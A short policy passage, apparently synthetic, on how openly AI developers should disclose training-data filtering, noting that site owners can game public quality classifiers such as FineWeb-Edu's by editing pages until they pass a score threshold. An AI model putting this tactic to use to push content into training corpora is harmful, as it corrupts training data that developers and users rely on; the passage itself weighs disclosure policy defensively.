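Site owners might exploit what developers reveal. Common Crawl already publishes a guide to staying visible in the crawls that train AI systems, and rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia can raise its quality score. Anyone can run FineWeb-Edu's public classifier on a draft and keep editing until the score passes 3. Knowing that code makes up half of a training mixture would help a spammer much less. A developer could therefore publish the weights of broad groups and show the detailed filter rules only to an auditor.
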